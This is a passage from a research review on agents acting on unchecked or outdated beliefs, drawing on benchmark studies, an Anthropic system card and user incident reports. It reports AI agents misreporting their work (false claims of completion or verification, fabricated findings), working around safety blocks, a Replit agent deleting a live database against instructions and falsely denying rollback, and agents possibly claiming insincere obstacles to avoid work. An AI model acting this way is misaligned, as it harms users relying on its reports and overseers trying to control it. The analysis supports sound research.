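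The count omits successful runs because Zhao and colleagues did not label the causes of errors in runs that passed. About 433 successful runs contained at least one error, and some of those errors may have been false limit beliefs, since an agent that wrongly believes the direct approach is unavailable may still find a workaround that passes the tests. The count also excludes runs that never finished, which would include those where an agent keeps trying to get around an imaginary obstacle until time runs out.

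The published tables also don't show how often each cause was followed by each behaviour. In about 284 failed runs, the agent mainly repaired the wrong problem, which is the behaviour most like a workaround. If cause and behaviour were unrelated, about 87 of the 363 false-premise runs would show this behaviour, or 5 percent of all valid runs. But they are probably related, and the totals allow any overlap from none of the 284 runs to all of them, or 16 percent of all valid runs. This range covers only one of the five behaviours, and a workaround could also end in useless checks or a fabricated success.

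Zhao and colleagues released their annotated runs and codebook, so a small team could produce the missing figure without running any new agents:

1. Read the decisive step in each of the 363 runs and separate limit beliefs from other premises. Do the same for the runs labelled output misreading, ignored signal and premature action.
2. Recreate the machine as it was at that step and run the cheap check, to confirm that the limit was not real. Terminal-Bench tasks run in containers, which are packaged copies of a complete system, so this is feasible for many runs.
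3. Record whether the agent then took a longer or riskier route because of the belief.
4. Repeat the exercise on a random sample of successful runs.

In a sample of 200 successful runs, a true rate of 10 percent would usually produce an estimate between about 6 and 14 percent. The second step is the hardest, because some commands give different results each time they run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* recreated 74 percent of the coding runs it tried.

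### Whether failures have a single decisive step

All of this assumes that a single step decided each failed run. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs and found that about 43 percent of the failures built up gradually, with no such step. Their annotators looked for the first mistake, judged by the evidence the agent had at the time. This guards against hindsight better than looking for the error that determined the outcome.

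*SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, excluded failed runs in which several errors mattered about equally. Zhao and colleagues labelled a decisive error in every failed run, so some of their labels may mark only one of several errors that contributed to the failure.

*Executable Prefix Values* tested such labels directly by restarting a small model, Qwen3.6-27B, from many points in each of 47 failed runs and counting how often it succeeded. If the chance of success falls sharply at one step, that step caused the failure. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the code. Nine of 32 restarts from before that step succeeded, and none from after it did.

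In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop made up at least half of the total loss in the chance of success. In the other 30, the loss was spread over several steps. The largest drop came at a median of 28 percent of the way through the run, which supports the claim that failures start early. Four AI judges also read the runs and marked the first mistake, but the chance of success had not dropped at all at about two-thirds of the marked steps tested. A human annotator did somewhat better, with no drop at 5 of 10 tested steps.

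Ten steps marked by one annotator are too few to discredit human labels in general, and that annotator was marking the first mistake, which isn't necessarily the most harmful. Still, the result is a reason to treat the 30.7 percent as a description of how failures look to careful readers. The share of failures that would disappear if agents held no false premises may be quite different.

Lock-in also seems to come later when it is measured by restarting the agent. The agent's chance of success became negligible a median of six steps after its largest drop, whereas Zhao and colleagues found a median of one step between the decisive error and lock-in. The agents and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that some runs that look lost could still be rescued, because the same agent would sometimes do better on another attempt from the same point.

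The two large studies found fairly similar recovery rates. Rahman and colleagues report that agents solved the task in 30.5 percent of runs that contained a first mistake. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the figure is about 27 percent if the 433 successful runs with errors are taken as a share of those runs plus all 1,184 failures. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both studies reused published Terminal-Bench runs and may have some in common.

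Recovery depended heavily on feedback. In software engineering, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76 percent of cases but solved the task 72 percent of the time, because failing tests and error reports exposed what they had missed. In computer use, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19 percent of tasks, because the environment gave them less feedback.

### Evidence that agents had and did not use

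The second condition for a false premise lock-in is that an easy check was available. The easiest check is to reread the log. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted how often that would have been enough in 95 failed runs, nearly all of them by teams of agents answering research questions. In 68 runs, or 72 percent, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents didn't use this evidence in 60 of those runs. They never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19.

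When an agent or a tool did flag a problem, the agents usually made a new plan or tried again. No response fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agents returned to the same loop.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a run from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. It believed it had asked Alex, but could have found the mistake by checking the recipient's name.

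Unused evidence was therefore present in 63 percent of the failed runs, twice the share of false premises in the terminal study, but the two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted contrary evidence for any kind of error, including wrong decisions and invented facts, while Zhao and colleagues counted false premises separately from ignored signals. The 63 percent figure is also less reliable, because Claude did all the annotation and no human checked a sample for agreement.

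### How other studies divide up failures

Most other studies sort failures in ways that hide false premises or merge them with something else. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang and colleagues have a category for false assumptions and chart its share within each of four kinds of task. However, the overall figure they state, 27.5 percent of failures, combines false assumptions with memory limits and forgotten instructions. An AI judge labeled more than 3,100 runs, after two experts reached an agreement of 0.61 on a trial set of 40.

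*AgentRx* (2026) classifies a run by the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover, much like a decisive error. Its nine categories, which *AgentAtlas* (2026) adopts with small changes of wording, include choosing the wrong tool and giving a tool the wrong argument. These describe what an agent did, and the same false belief could lead to either, so nobody can use the categories to count false beliefs.

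*SearchAuditor* comes closer, because its categories depend on what happened to the decisive evidence. It has separate categories for agents that never looked for the evidence (a gap in coverage), agents that relied on a source without verifying it, and agents that accepted an answer despite an explicit mismatch with the task. A similar scheme for terminal runs would distinguish agents that never ran the check from agents that had the result and explained it away.

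Rahman and colleagues use the most detailed scheme, with 78 observed types of mistake. One type is assuming that a tool or version is present when it isn't, the reverse of a false limit belief. Two AI judges assigned the types, but their agreement on individual types was only 0.30, so Rahman and colleagues draw conclusions only about broader families of mistakes, where agreement was 0.66.

An older study, *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), analysed 150 software problems that at least one of three tools had failed to fix. The most common underlying cause was flawed reasoning that led the agent to persist with a flawed plan. The study did not measure whether a false premise lay behind the plan. All three tools used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

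### Runs that succeed, and beliefs that outlast a run

A count must include successful runs to show how often agents hold false beliefs, rather than only how often those beliefs lead to failure. *StateMirror* (2026) reports such a count for a related error, the hallucinated tool call, in which an agent uses a tool on the basis of something untrue about its environment. At least one such call appeared in 46.6 percent of failed coding runs and 32.3 percent of successful ones. Among runs with the error, failed runs averaged 5.3 such calls and successful runs averaged 3.1.

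Most hallucinated calls are probably not lock-ins, because a call to something that doesn't exist tends to fail at once. But if false limit beliefs are even roughly as common in successful runs as these calls are, counting the beliefs only in failed runs misses a large share of them.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a clear case of a false limit belief with a workaround. Agents explored a simulated world and kept written notes. One agent wrote that its "Place" action could not stack blocks reliably and that it should throw them instead, although placing blocks worked. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief from the notes, the agent built significantly taller towers.

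This is stronger evidence of harm than an annotator's label, because the researchers removed the belief and measured the difference. It comes from a single agent and gives no rate. But it shows a harm that counts of separate runs miss, since a belief an agent writes down can affect every later task for which it reads the notes.

### Newer models

Zhao and colleagues studied models from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. Failure counts for newer models use coarser categories. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each. It classifies 97.0 percent of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 96.4 percent of Claude Opus 5's as tool usage. This category covers failures to recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup, including some where the agent carries on as if an action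 had worked. False premises probably account for some of these failures, but fixed rules assigned the categories from visible signs in the log, so the categories cannot show what an agent believed.

*DevicesWorld* (2026) tests agents on tasks that span several devices and records how failed runs end. In 75.0 percent of its failed runs, GPT-5.5 reported that it had finished, but a check of the devices showed that it had not. Some of these reports presumably rested on the false premise that an earlier action had succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.8, 39.1 percent of failed runs ended because the agent used up its budget. A long, fruitless workaround would also end this way.

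Higher pass rates alone should mean that fewer runs fail because of a false premise. Rahman and colleagues used a set of runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a later version of the benchmark, in which 81.8 percent of single attempts passed. If false premises still caused 30.7 percent of failures there, they would cause about 6 percent of runs to fail instead of 20 percent. But their share of failures may have risen or fallen. Newer models may check more of their assumptions, which would lower it, but if their knowledge and skill have improved faster than their checking, false premises would cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

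## What developers and users report from real use

Benchmark runs start on a clean machine with a written task and end with a test. In ordinary work, an agent often joins a project with a long history, a user can interrupt it, and there may be no test at the end. Developers' and users' published accounts of such work are more useful for seeing how unchecked beliefs arise, and who corrects them, than for estimating how common those beliefs are.

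The most detailed account is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a model released in June 2026. Fable 5 is for general use, while Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable's safeguards and is only for vetted partners. The system card, a long report of tests published with the release, includes a review of how Anthropic's staff had used a nearly final version.

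### 886 sessions at Anthropic

The review covered 886 sessions of everyday use. Claude screened the transcripts with two prompts, one for problems that were unambiguous and seemed fixable, and one for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. Anthropic then grouped the issues into clusters and published an example from each of five of the clusters.

| Cluster | Sessions | Share of 886 | Printed example |
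|---|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% | Called a faulty software release healthy |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% | Vouched for a report workflow it had never run |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% | Tried to avoid a second review of its code |
| Ignored an instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% | Built a screenshot tool it did not need |
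| Invented details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% | Reported a security flaw from a test it had not run |

None of these clusters is a count of lock-ins, because an unverified guess can be right and a wrong one may not affect later work. The cluster of nine workarounds is about agents that treat a safety mechanism's real refusal as an obstacle to get around, which is a different problem from lock-in, although it sounds the closest.

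The faulty release meets all three conditions for a false premise lock-in. An employee had just switched on a change to a live system and asked the agent to watch it. After about six minutes, the agent reported that everything looked healthy and errors were steady. It had searched for only one error by name, while 77,000 errors of another kind accumulated under different names. An hour later, it still saw no reason to switch the change off. Listing all the errors would have shown that the agent was wrong.

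Once the incident was obvious, the agent estimated that 37,000 to 54,000 requests were affected, when the real figure was around a million. It also blamed the incident for an alert that had gone off three and a half minutes before the change. It had repeated this claim from a subagent (another copy of the model, working on part of the job) without comparing the times. The user asked whether it was sure. Later in the session, the agent said that on three occasions the user's doubts had exposed a real error.

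Two of the other examples are less clear. In one, the agent rebuilt a workflow that produces a revenue report, checked it in several ways without running it, and told the user that it was "verified end-to-end". The user ran it and it failed at once, before the false belief could affect further work. In the other, the agent suspected that two stored credentials with the same name could be confused. It opened a session to test this, did nothing in it, and reported the confusion as a finding. Sixty turns later the user asked for proof, and the agent found that the test session was empty. Anthropic does not say whether the flaw was real, so the agent may have been right even though it had not tested the claim.

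Anthropic chose these examples partly for their severity, and used them to support its judgement that the model could not replace its research staff. The counts are less selective, but they depend on automated screening for which Anthropic gives no error rate. If the 886 sessions were a random sample, chance alone would put the true rate for the largest cluster between about 3 and 6 percent. Screening errors could widen that range considerably. If 100 sessions belonged in that cluster, and Claude found 35 of them and wrongly flagged six others, it would still report 41, but the true rate would be 11 percent. If it missed none but only 25 of its 41 flags were right, the true rate would be under 3 percent.

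The screening probably misses more false beliefs about limits than it flags by mistake. In four of the five printed examples, the error emerged during the session because something failed, the user objected, or the agent found an old note. If nobody challenged a false belief about a limit, the transcript would show only an agent taking a sensible detour around an obstacle and a user accepting the result. The prompt about competent employees would also miss any false limit that might have fooled a good engineer.

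The 4.6 percent is far below the roughly 20 percent of benchmark runs that failed because of a false premise, but the models, the tasks and the way of reading the logs all differ. Someone deciding whether to believe an agent that says "this can't be done" needs a different figure, the share of such statements that are false. To calculate it, a reviewer would have to check every limit the agents reported, including the real ones, against the system.

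### The screenshot tool

The session that looks most like a workaround is in the cluster of four. An employee asked the agent to plan improvements to a website's interface, and the agent needed screenshots to do this. It had memory files (notes that Claude keeps between sessions) but did not check them for a way to take screenshots.

Instead it built its own tool. By turn 84 it had settled on using JavaScript to change what Chrome displayed and the operating system's `screencapture` command to save the picture. At turn 87 it noticed that Chrome's front window was a video meeting the user was attending. It wrote that it should not take over the window, capture the screen or visibly operate the browser during a call. According to Anthropic, it used the tool anyway and risked interrupting the meeting.

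At turn 119 the agent recalled a note about this. The user preferred scripts written with Playwright, a library for controlling a browser from code, and the note contained a method that had already worked on the same computer and project. Two turns later the agent had captured all 34 target screens.

The agent could easily have checked its notes. Its later actions also depended on not having read them, because it changed method as soon as it recalled the right one. It is doubtful that the agent held a false belief, since in the printed excerpts it never says that the usual method was unavailable or forbidden, and only calls its own tool "the efficient approach".

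The agent seems to have overlooked a ready-made method, like the people in Duncker's experiment who did not think of standing the candle in the box. Its behavior could be described as falsely assuming that no such method existed, but almost any inefficient choice assumes that there is nothing better. If all of them counted, lock-in would just mean inefficiency. In the sudo run, by contrast, the agent explicitly said that it lacked permission.

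The detour was still a mistake, and it wasted up to 35 turns. If searching the notes takes one turn, the search was worthwhile as soon as the agent saw a 3 percent chance of finding a better method there. The meeting strengthened the case for searching, because continuing could now disrupt the user's call. The agent recognized that danger at turn 87 but took another 32 turns to recall the note.

### Tests of thoroughness and overconfidence

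Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 for diligence and compared it with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

| What the model had to do | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Analyse data with code that contained a flaw, or data that did | Noticed every flaw, as Opus 4.8 did, but was less likely to fix it |
| Summarize a coding session in which something had failed | Slightly more likely than Opus 4.8 to leave out the failure |
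| Answer questions that required tracing code through several files | Missed one question, about level with Opus 4.8 |
| Give the exact command for an unfamiliar tool, with no way to look it up | Always admitted that it did not know |
| Check a teammate's subtly wrong command for an unfamiliar tool | Less careful than Opus 4.8 |

One of the flawed programs treated people with no recorded age as 0 years old. Opus 4.8 corrected this and told the user. Mythos 5 left the zeros in and warned that they lowered the results, but it called them a "convention". Leaving someone else's code alone is defensible, but calling the flaw a convention is a guess about what the programmer intended, and nothing in the printed exchange supports it.

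When a teammate supplied an incorrect command, Mythos 5 tended to run it, see that it was wrong and correct itself, whereas Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first. Running a command is a good way to check it if the command is harmless, so we can learn little from this test about false beliefs about a tool's limits. A closer test would have the teammate claim that the tool lacks an option it has, because a model that believed this would have no reason to run anything.

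Other results suggest that Mythos 5 tends to assume it can do what it is asked. Anthropic gave it 500 prompts that asked it to run code, read a file or do something similar, but did not supply the necessary tool. It avoided making up a result in 87 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent for Opus 4.8. When a prompt referred to something missing, such as an attachment, the figures were 82 and 91 percent. Anthropic also altered computer tasks so that the intended route was impossible, for example by asking the model to forward an email that did not exist. The right response was to report the problem, but Mythos 5 was slightly more likely than Opus 4.8 to complete the task in some improper way.

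All of these obstacles are real, so a model that gave up at every apparent obstacle would do very well. Adding tasks that only look impossible would show whether a model can tell real obstacles from apparent ones. Without them, a developer who trains a model to stop at obstacles could make false limit beliefs more common and see only improving scores.

The diligence tests are also short and simple. Anthropic calls them "toy" evaluations and says they are less predictive of the model's behavior in long contexts, where Anthropic most expects these failures. That may be why the model could score almost perfectly on tracing code and still miss its own notes in the screenshot session. The test consisted entirely of investigating, but in the session the agent had to think of investigating while it was busy with another task.

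### The September and November models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes much the same failings but gives no session counts or quoted examples. Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims. It sometimes kept trying actions that were not working. Anthropic considered these weaknesses more modest than in some earlier models. Anthropic also saw fewer reckless actions but attributed this partly to stronger controls on its internal systems, so the model itself may have improved less than the drop suggests.

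In a new test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date, and asked it to find the causes of problems that engineers had since solved. It did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic suggests that it may have done worse than Opus 5 because it tends to run shorter investigations on the same budget. If so, it resembles the doctors who settled on a diagnosis too soon, though a short investigation can also be efficient.

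The clearest progress is in how accurately models report their own work. During training, an automated classifier looked for episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks that the older models had also trained on, the rate was 0.59 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18 percent for Mythos 5.1. The 16 sessions in the June review amount to 1.8 percent, ten times the Mythos 5.1 rate, but comparing the two doesn't show whether models are less honest in real use, because the classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions and the figures describe different models doing different work. Even when a model reports its work accurately, the work may still be based on a false premise.

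The same behaviour can look common or rare depending on the unit counted. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single model responses). In the June review, workarounds appeared in 1 percent of sessions, at least a hundred times the rate. But one session can contain hundreds of responses, and the one with the faulty release ran past turn 480. If sessions average 400 responses and one session in a hundred contains a single workaround, the rate per response is 0.0025 percent. The two published figures could therefore come from models that work around restrictions equally often.

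Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the models in the November release communicated more clearly than earlier ones. This could help users notice unsupported claims, but it isn't evidence that the models check more of their assumptions.

### Two accounts from users

Users mostly write about agents when something has gone badly wrong, and nobody counts the sessions without such failures. The two accounts below, which Ars Technica reported in July 2025, are anecdotes about tools that are now old.

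Jason Lemkin, who runs a business community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes. It then told him that rolling the database back to an earlier state could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked.

This is a clearer false claim about a limit than anything in the printed sessions from Anthropic. It also shows that users, not just agents, could act on such a claim. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have spent days rebuilding the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. That would explain why it did not know about the rollback, but not why it was so sure that there wasn't one.

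In the other account, a product manager asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that works through typed commands, to move some files into a new folder. By the user's own analysis, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had succeeded. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, so each file overwrote the one before it. The agent could have caught the mistake with a read-back (checking the stored result after an action), here by listing the folder before moving anything into it. Like GPT-5 in the wrong directory, the agent wrongly believed that an action had succeeded. It did encounter evidence to the contrary, but only after the files were gone.

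### Obstacles that the agent may not believe in

The accounts above read most naturally as sincere mistakes. But an agent with some other reason to avoid the work could also report an obstacle that it does not believe exists. Its message to the user would look the same in either case.

A developer can rarely tell from a single log whether a false obstacle was an honest mistake or an insincere report, but it could help to give the agent the same coding tasks under two different descriptions of what the work is for. Honest mistakes about what a program can do should be about as common under both. If the agent reported false obstacles in 5 percent of runs under one description and 12 percent under the other, and chance could not explain the gap, something besides honest error would be contributing to the false reports. The developer still would not know which individual runs were insincere,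 because ordinary mistakes could account for 5 of every 12 false obstacles under the second description.

Anthropic looked for Mythos 5's unstated reasons with a method that translates a model's internal activity into short phrases. In some cases the model stopped work early, and the phrases referred to fatigue or to worry about running out of its text budget, neither of which it mentioned in its output. In another case it described an image that was not there, while the phrases repeatedly described its account as fabricated. Anthropic warns that the method can produce false descriptions and does not treat the phrases as reliable readings of what a model is thinking. The cases also come from transcripts that other monitors had flagged, so they don't show how often this behavior occurs.

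If an agent claims that an obstacle blocks the direct route, developers can show it that the route is open. An agent that was honestly mistaken should then take the route, while one with another reason for avoiding the work may claim a new obstacle. Ignoring the correction wouldn't prove that the agent had such a reason, though, because agents also ignore corrections without any apparent motive, as in some of the failed research runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined.

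## Experiments that leave agents with an outdated belief

Logs from real work seldom show where an agent's false belief came from or what the agent would have done without it. An experimenter can find out by teaching an agent a fact, changing the environment so that the fact is no longer true, and giving the same task to agents that never learned the fact. Luchins used much the same design in his water jar experiments with people, and several researchers have now tried it on language models.

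The early attempts tested models on questions instead of running them as agents. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) gave arithmetic problems to two Llama 3.1 models from Meta and to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some problems had a shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can ignore the repeated 7 and add the other two numbers. If practice on problems without a shortcut created a mental set, the models should have needed more steps on the shortcut problems afterwards. In the problems they solved, they used the same number of steps with and without practice, and their accuracy mostly rose after practice. GPT-4o went from two correct answers out of six to four. Haq and colleagues still saw signs of a mental set, because the models took three steps when told to reason step by step, but they also took three steps without practice. With six problems per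 condition, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

Those models are now several generations old, and current ones solve such sums easily. The newer experiments also test agents that call tools, so researchers can see whether an agent checks anything before it acts and can use a program to compare the result with what the user asked for.

### A calendar field that changed its name

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, ran the closest agent counterpart to the water jar experiment. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail, and tested six models. Agents without experience did a single task. Agents with valid experience first did a similar task on the same version, while agents with out-of-date experience first did one on the other version. The earlier task counted as experience only if the agent got it right, so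 every experienced agent had a method that had worked.

In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scheduled an event and listed the participants in a field called `attendees`, as the calendar required. The calendar then renamed the field `guests`, and the tool definition, a description of the tool's inputs that the agent receives with each request, changed to match. For the next event, the agent used `attendees` again. The calendar replied that it had accepted the request, but it ignored the field it didn't recognize and stored an event with no participants. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the event. Without the earlier task, the same model used `guests` and got everything right.

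Other changes replaced an event's end time with its length, or the priority label "urgent" with "p0". Some kept a number's range but changed its meaning, so that priority 1 went from highest to lowest. None of the changes caused an error message. Real services have similar problems. The documentation of the to-do list service Todoist and two programs that connect agents to it are inconsistent about whether priority 1 or priority 4 is the highest. Xu and colleagues also cite tests of five live interfaces, four of which ignored an unknown field without returning an error.

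| Where the agent could find the current rule | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere: the documentation gives a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Documentation only, for a field or value | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Documentation only, for the meaning of a number | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Documentation and tool definition, for a field or value | 100% | 100% | 49% |

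The figures are the share of final tasks that agents completed correctly. In the top row, the documentation was incomplete, so agents without experience had to guess. They did well when the service followed a common convention. They always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40 percent of the time when it was month 0. Agents with out-of-date experience always used the old meaning first, and most never corrected the mistake.

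That row shows the most dramatic result, but it is weak evidence that the agent made a mistake. The user had told the agent what the numbers meant during the earlier task, and nothing had since contradicted this. The agent could have discovered the change only by looking at the stored result. Relying on experience was also a good policy overall. If a share *q* of its tasks came after a change, an agent with experience would succeed in 100 − 77*q* percent of them, compared with 63 percent for an agent without it. Experience would therefore lower the agent's success rate only if *q* exceeded about 0.48, or nearly half of all tasks.

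The failures in the bottom row are much harder to excuse, because the new field or value was in the tool definition and the agent did not need to look anything up. Agents that had never used the tool got it right every time, while experienced agents failed on half their tasks. The gap is nearly as wide as the one between trained and untrained people on Luchins's extinction problem. But people solving that problem could see that their formula gave the wrong amount of water, whereas the agents received confirmation that the calendar had accepted their request. Xu and colleagues point out the resemblance in behaviour but do not claim a shared mechanism.

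The agents' false belief also differed from the one in the sudo run. They thought an old method still worked, whereas the false belief in the sudo run was that something was impossible.

### Why the agents did not notice

Agents could always find the current documentation with one search. Agents without experience ran that search in every run where nothing else listed the fields, and in 70 percent of runs where a number could have more than one meaning. Agents with experience did so in at most 6 percent of runs, whether their experience was valid or out of date. Before making a change, they often wrote that they already knew the format. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the definition no longer listed a field but used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." An announcement that the service had changed barely helped.

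An agent can't tell whether its experience is out of date until it checks, so it understandably treats valid and outdated experience alike. Whether a search is worthwhile depends on how likely a change is. The agents couldn't estimate that likelihood, but they almost never searched, as if it were close to zero.

Users would have had trouble spotting the failures. With complete documentation, 347 of the 348 failed runs with out-of-date experience ended with the agent saying the task was done. With incomplete documentation, 92 percent of such runs did. The agent probably believed what it said, since the service had reported success, but it had not checked what the service stored.

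Reading back the result would usually have caught the error. Xu and colleagues traced 350 runs in which the agent had out-of-date experience, complete documentation and a full tool definition. In 184 of them, the agent used the old form and did not read back the result, and 183 of these failed. In another 97, it used the old form but read back the result, and 94 succeeded.

Read-backs also explain much of the difference between models. In these runs, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded every time and MiniMax-M3 only 5 percent of the time. Qwen3.8-Flash's first attempt used the old form in 88 percent of runs, so it was no better at noticing the change beforehand. But it read back the result after every write and corrected its mistakes, which MiniMax-M3 never did.

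### More practice, and experience kept in notes

More experience made the problem worse. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 46 percent of the time after one earlier task of the same kind, 33 percent after three, and 26 percent after ten. Crooks and McNeil found a similar effect of extra practice in people solving jar problems.

In those tests, the earlier tasks were still in the conversation. Many agents start each session fresh and rely on stored notes, so Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with several kinds of memory. This time the final request depended on the earlier one. For example, the user asked the agent to invite "my review panel", whose members they had named earlier. Without memory of the earlier task, agents succeeded in 3 to 10 percent of runs.

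| Where the agent's experience was | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|
| In the conversation | 100% | 47% |
| In a file of notes the agent had written | 99% | 72% |
| In the three most relevant entries from those notes | 96% | 76% |
| In a reusable script, with notes | 91% | 61% |

Notes did less harm than a full conversation, but agents still carried over the old method with every kind of memory. Xu and colleagues did not test why notes were safer. One reason may be that only 60 to 73 percent of the note files recorded the old field or value, the detail that later changed. Agents with notes also searched the documentation more often, in 24 to 34 percent of runs.

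Agents also pick up habits from their history. For some earlier tasks, Xu and colleagues wrote the history themselves instead of having the agents do the task, as many studies of agent memory do. When the written history included a read-back, agents usually copied that step and succeeded 88 percent of the time despite the change. They succeeded 58 percent of the time when the written history had no read-back, and 46 percent when they had done the earlier task themselves. An experiment with a carefully written history can therefore make agents look far less prone to this failure than they are.

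### A note that blocks could not be stacked

The agents in *Experience Rot* held beliefs that had once been true. In *Is this machine playing?*, by contrast, the agent that had notes with an instruction to stack blocks by throwing them instead of placing them had independently reached a false conclusion about a limit.

The agent was one of thirteen running on Claude Opus 4.7, each spending 30 hours on its own simulated island. The island and the conversation reset every hour, and only the agent's files carried over. Placing blocks takes some precision. Another agent found that a block would go down at one height but not at another, and saw a block land beside a tower before it got the height right. If the first agent had a few failures like these, it may have concluded too soon that the method was unreliable.

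To show that the note did harm, the researchers compared ten one-hour attempts to build the tallest possible tower, five with the notes intact and five with the false belief erased from them.

Experience helped the agents with most other goals. When the goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible, 8 of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with 2 of 13 agents new to the island. On the tallest-tower goal, the experienced agents did no better overall, and two of them built towers only four blocks high, shorter than any newcomer's.

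A different agent had recorded that a rock on the island could not be placed. It later tried again at a greater height and succeeded. Within its first two hours it was using the rock as a step to reach the island's highest point. It is unclear why this agent tested its belief and the tower builder did not. Perhaps it was because this agent badly needed the rock, while the builder had a workaround that was good enough. Sheridan and Reingold's chess players similarly stuck with a familiar move when it was passable and dropped it when it was a blunder.

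### A ban that no longer applied

Agents can also inherit a restriction from someone else's notes. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line notes about a business whose results were getting worse. According to one note, a targeted discount had driven customers away and must not be used again. A later record had withdrawn this ban, but nobody had updated the note. Before deciding what to do, the agent could look up the records behind two of the six notes. If it chose the note about the discount, it would see that the ban had been withdrawn.

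The agents looked up that note in about 20 percent of runs. When Nakayashiki removed only the bad result and the ban from the note, they looked it up in 67 percent, so agents seem to check a note less often when it states a firm rule. In the runs where the ban had been withdrawn, the agents still followed it 77 percent of the time.

The agents stopped following the ban once they saw the evidence, so the failure was almost entirely in choosing what to check. Agents used the discount in all 32 runs where they had chosen to look up the right record, but in only 2 of the other 118.

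That choice depended heavily on how many checks the agent had.

| Checks allowed | Looked up the ban | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | 89% | 67% |

With one or two checks, agents looked up the ban less often than chance, but with four they looked it up more often than chance. They seem to have given it low priority rather than ignored it, and low priority is enough to cause the failure when checks are scarce.

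This was not clearly poor judgement, because the agents had to choose their checks before a competitor's second price cut made the discount tempting, and they could not choose again afterwards. An agent with no plan to offer a discount has little reason to check whether discounts are still banned. Nakayashiki does not claim that the agents' choices were irrational on average. An agent in real use may do better to check a limit when it is about to obey it, because by then it knows how much depends on the answer.

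This study covers stronger models than *Experience Rot*, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. All six models in the main experiment followed the outdated ban less often when Nakayashiki used one of two checks to show them the right record. But the rates for individual models are unreliable. Claude Sonnet 5 failed to look up the ban in 24 percent of runs in the main experiment but 64 percent in a later repetition, and Nakayashiki could not explain the difference.

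### Tools that stop working

An outdated ban and a renamed calendar field give no sign that anything is wrong. Agents might do better when the old method visibly fails, as it does in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. There, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and is told only whether each choice was right. Once the person has worked out the rule, the tester changes it without warning. Psychologists then count how often the person keeps sorting by the old rule.

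Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, built a version of this test with tools in place of cards. The agent arranged meetings over 90 turns and had three groups of five tools for finding a free time. All the tools took the same inputs and did the same job, but only one group worked at a time, and the others reported failure without explanation. The working group changed after turn 15 and could change again after turns 40 and 65. At each of those last two points, Ye saved the session and continued it in three ways, one of which kept the same group working. Comparing the other continuations with that one shows how much of any drop in performance came from the change.

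The table gives the share of turns on which agents did the job correctly after turn 40, in 16 runs per model.

| Model | Same group keeps working | An earlier group works again | A group that had never worked starts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 did best, largely because it called tools from several groups on the same turn. Claude Opus 4.8 also did this, and in a smaller test of six runs it completed 99 percent of turns after a new group started working. Ye's main score penalizes this approach because it takes the share of the agent's calls that went to the working group for each change and multiplies these shares together. An agent that called all three groups equally would do every job correctly but score 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.11, after two changes.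 GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 in the runs that moved to a new group after turn 40. The completion rate is therefore more useful for detecting lock-in.

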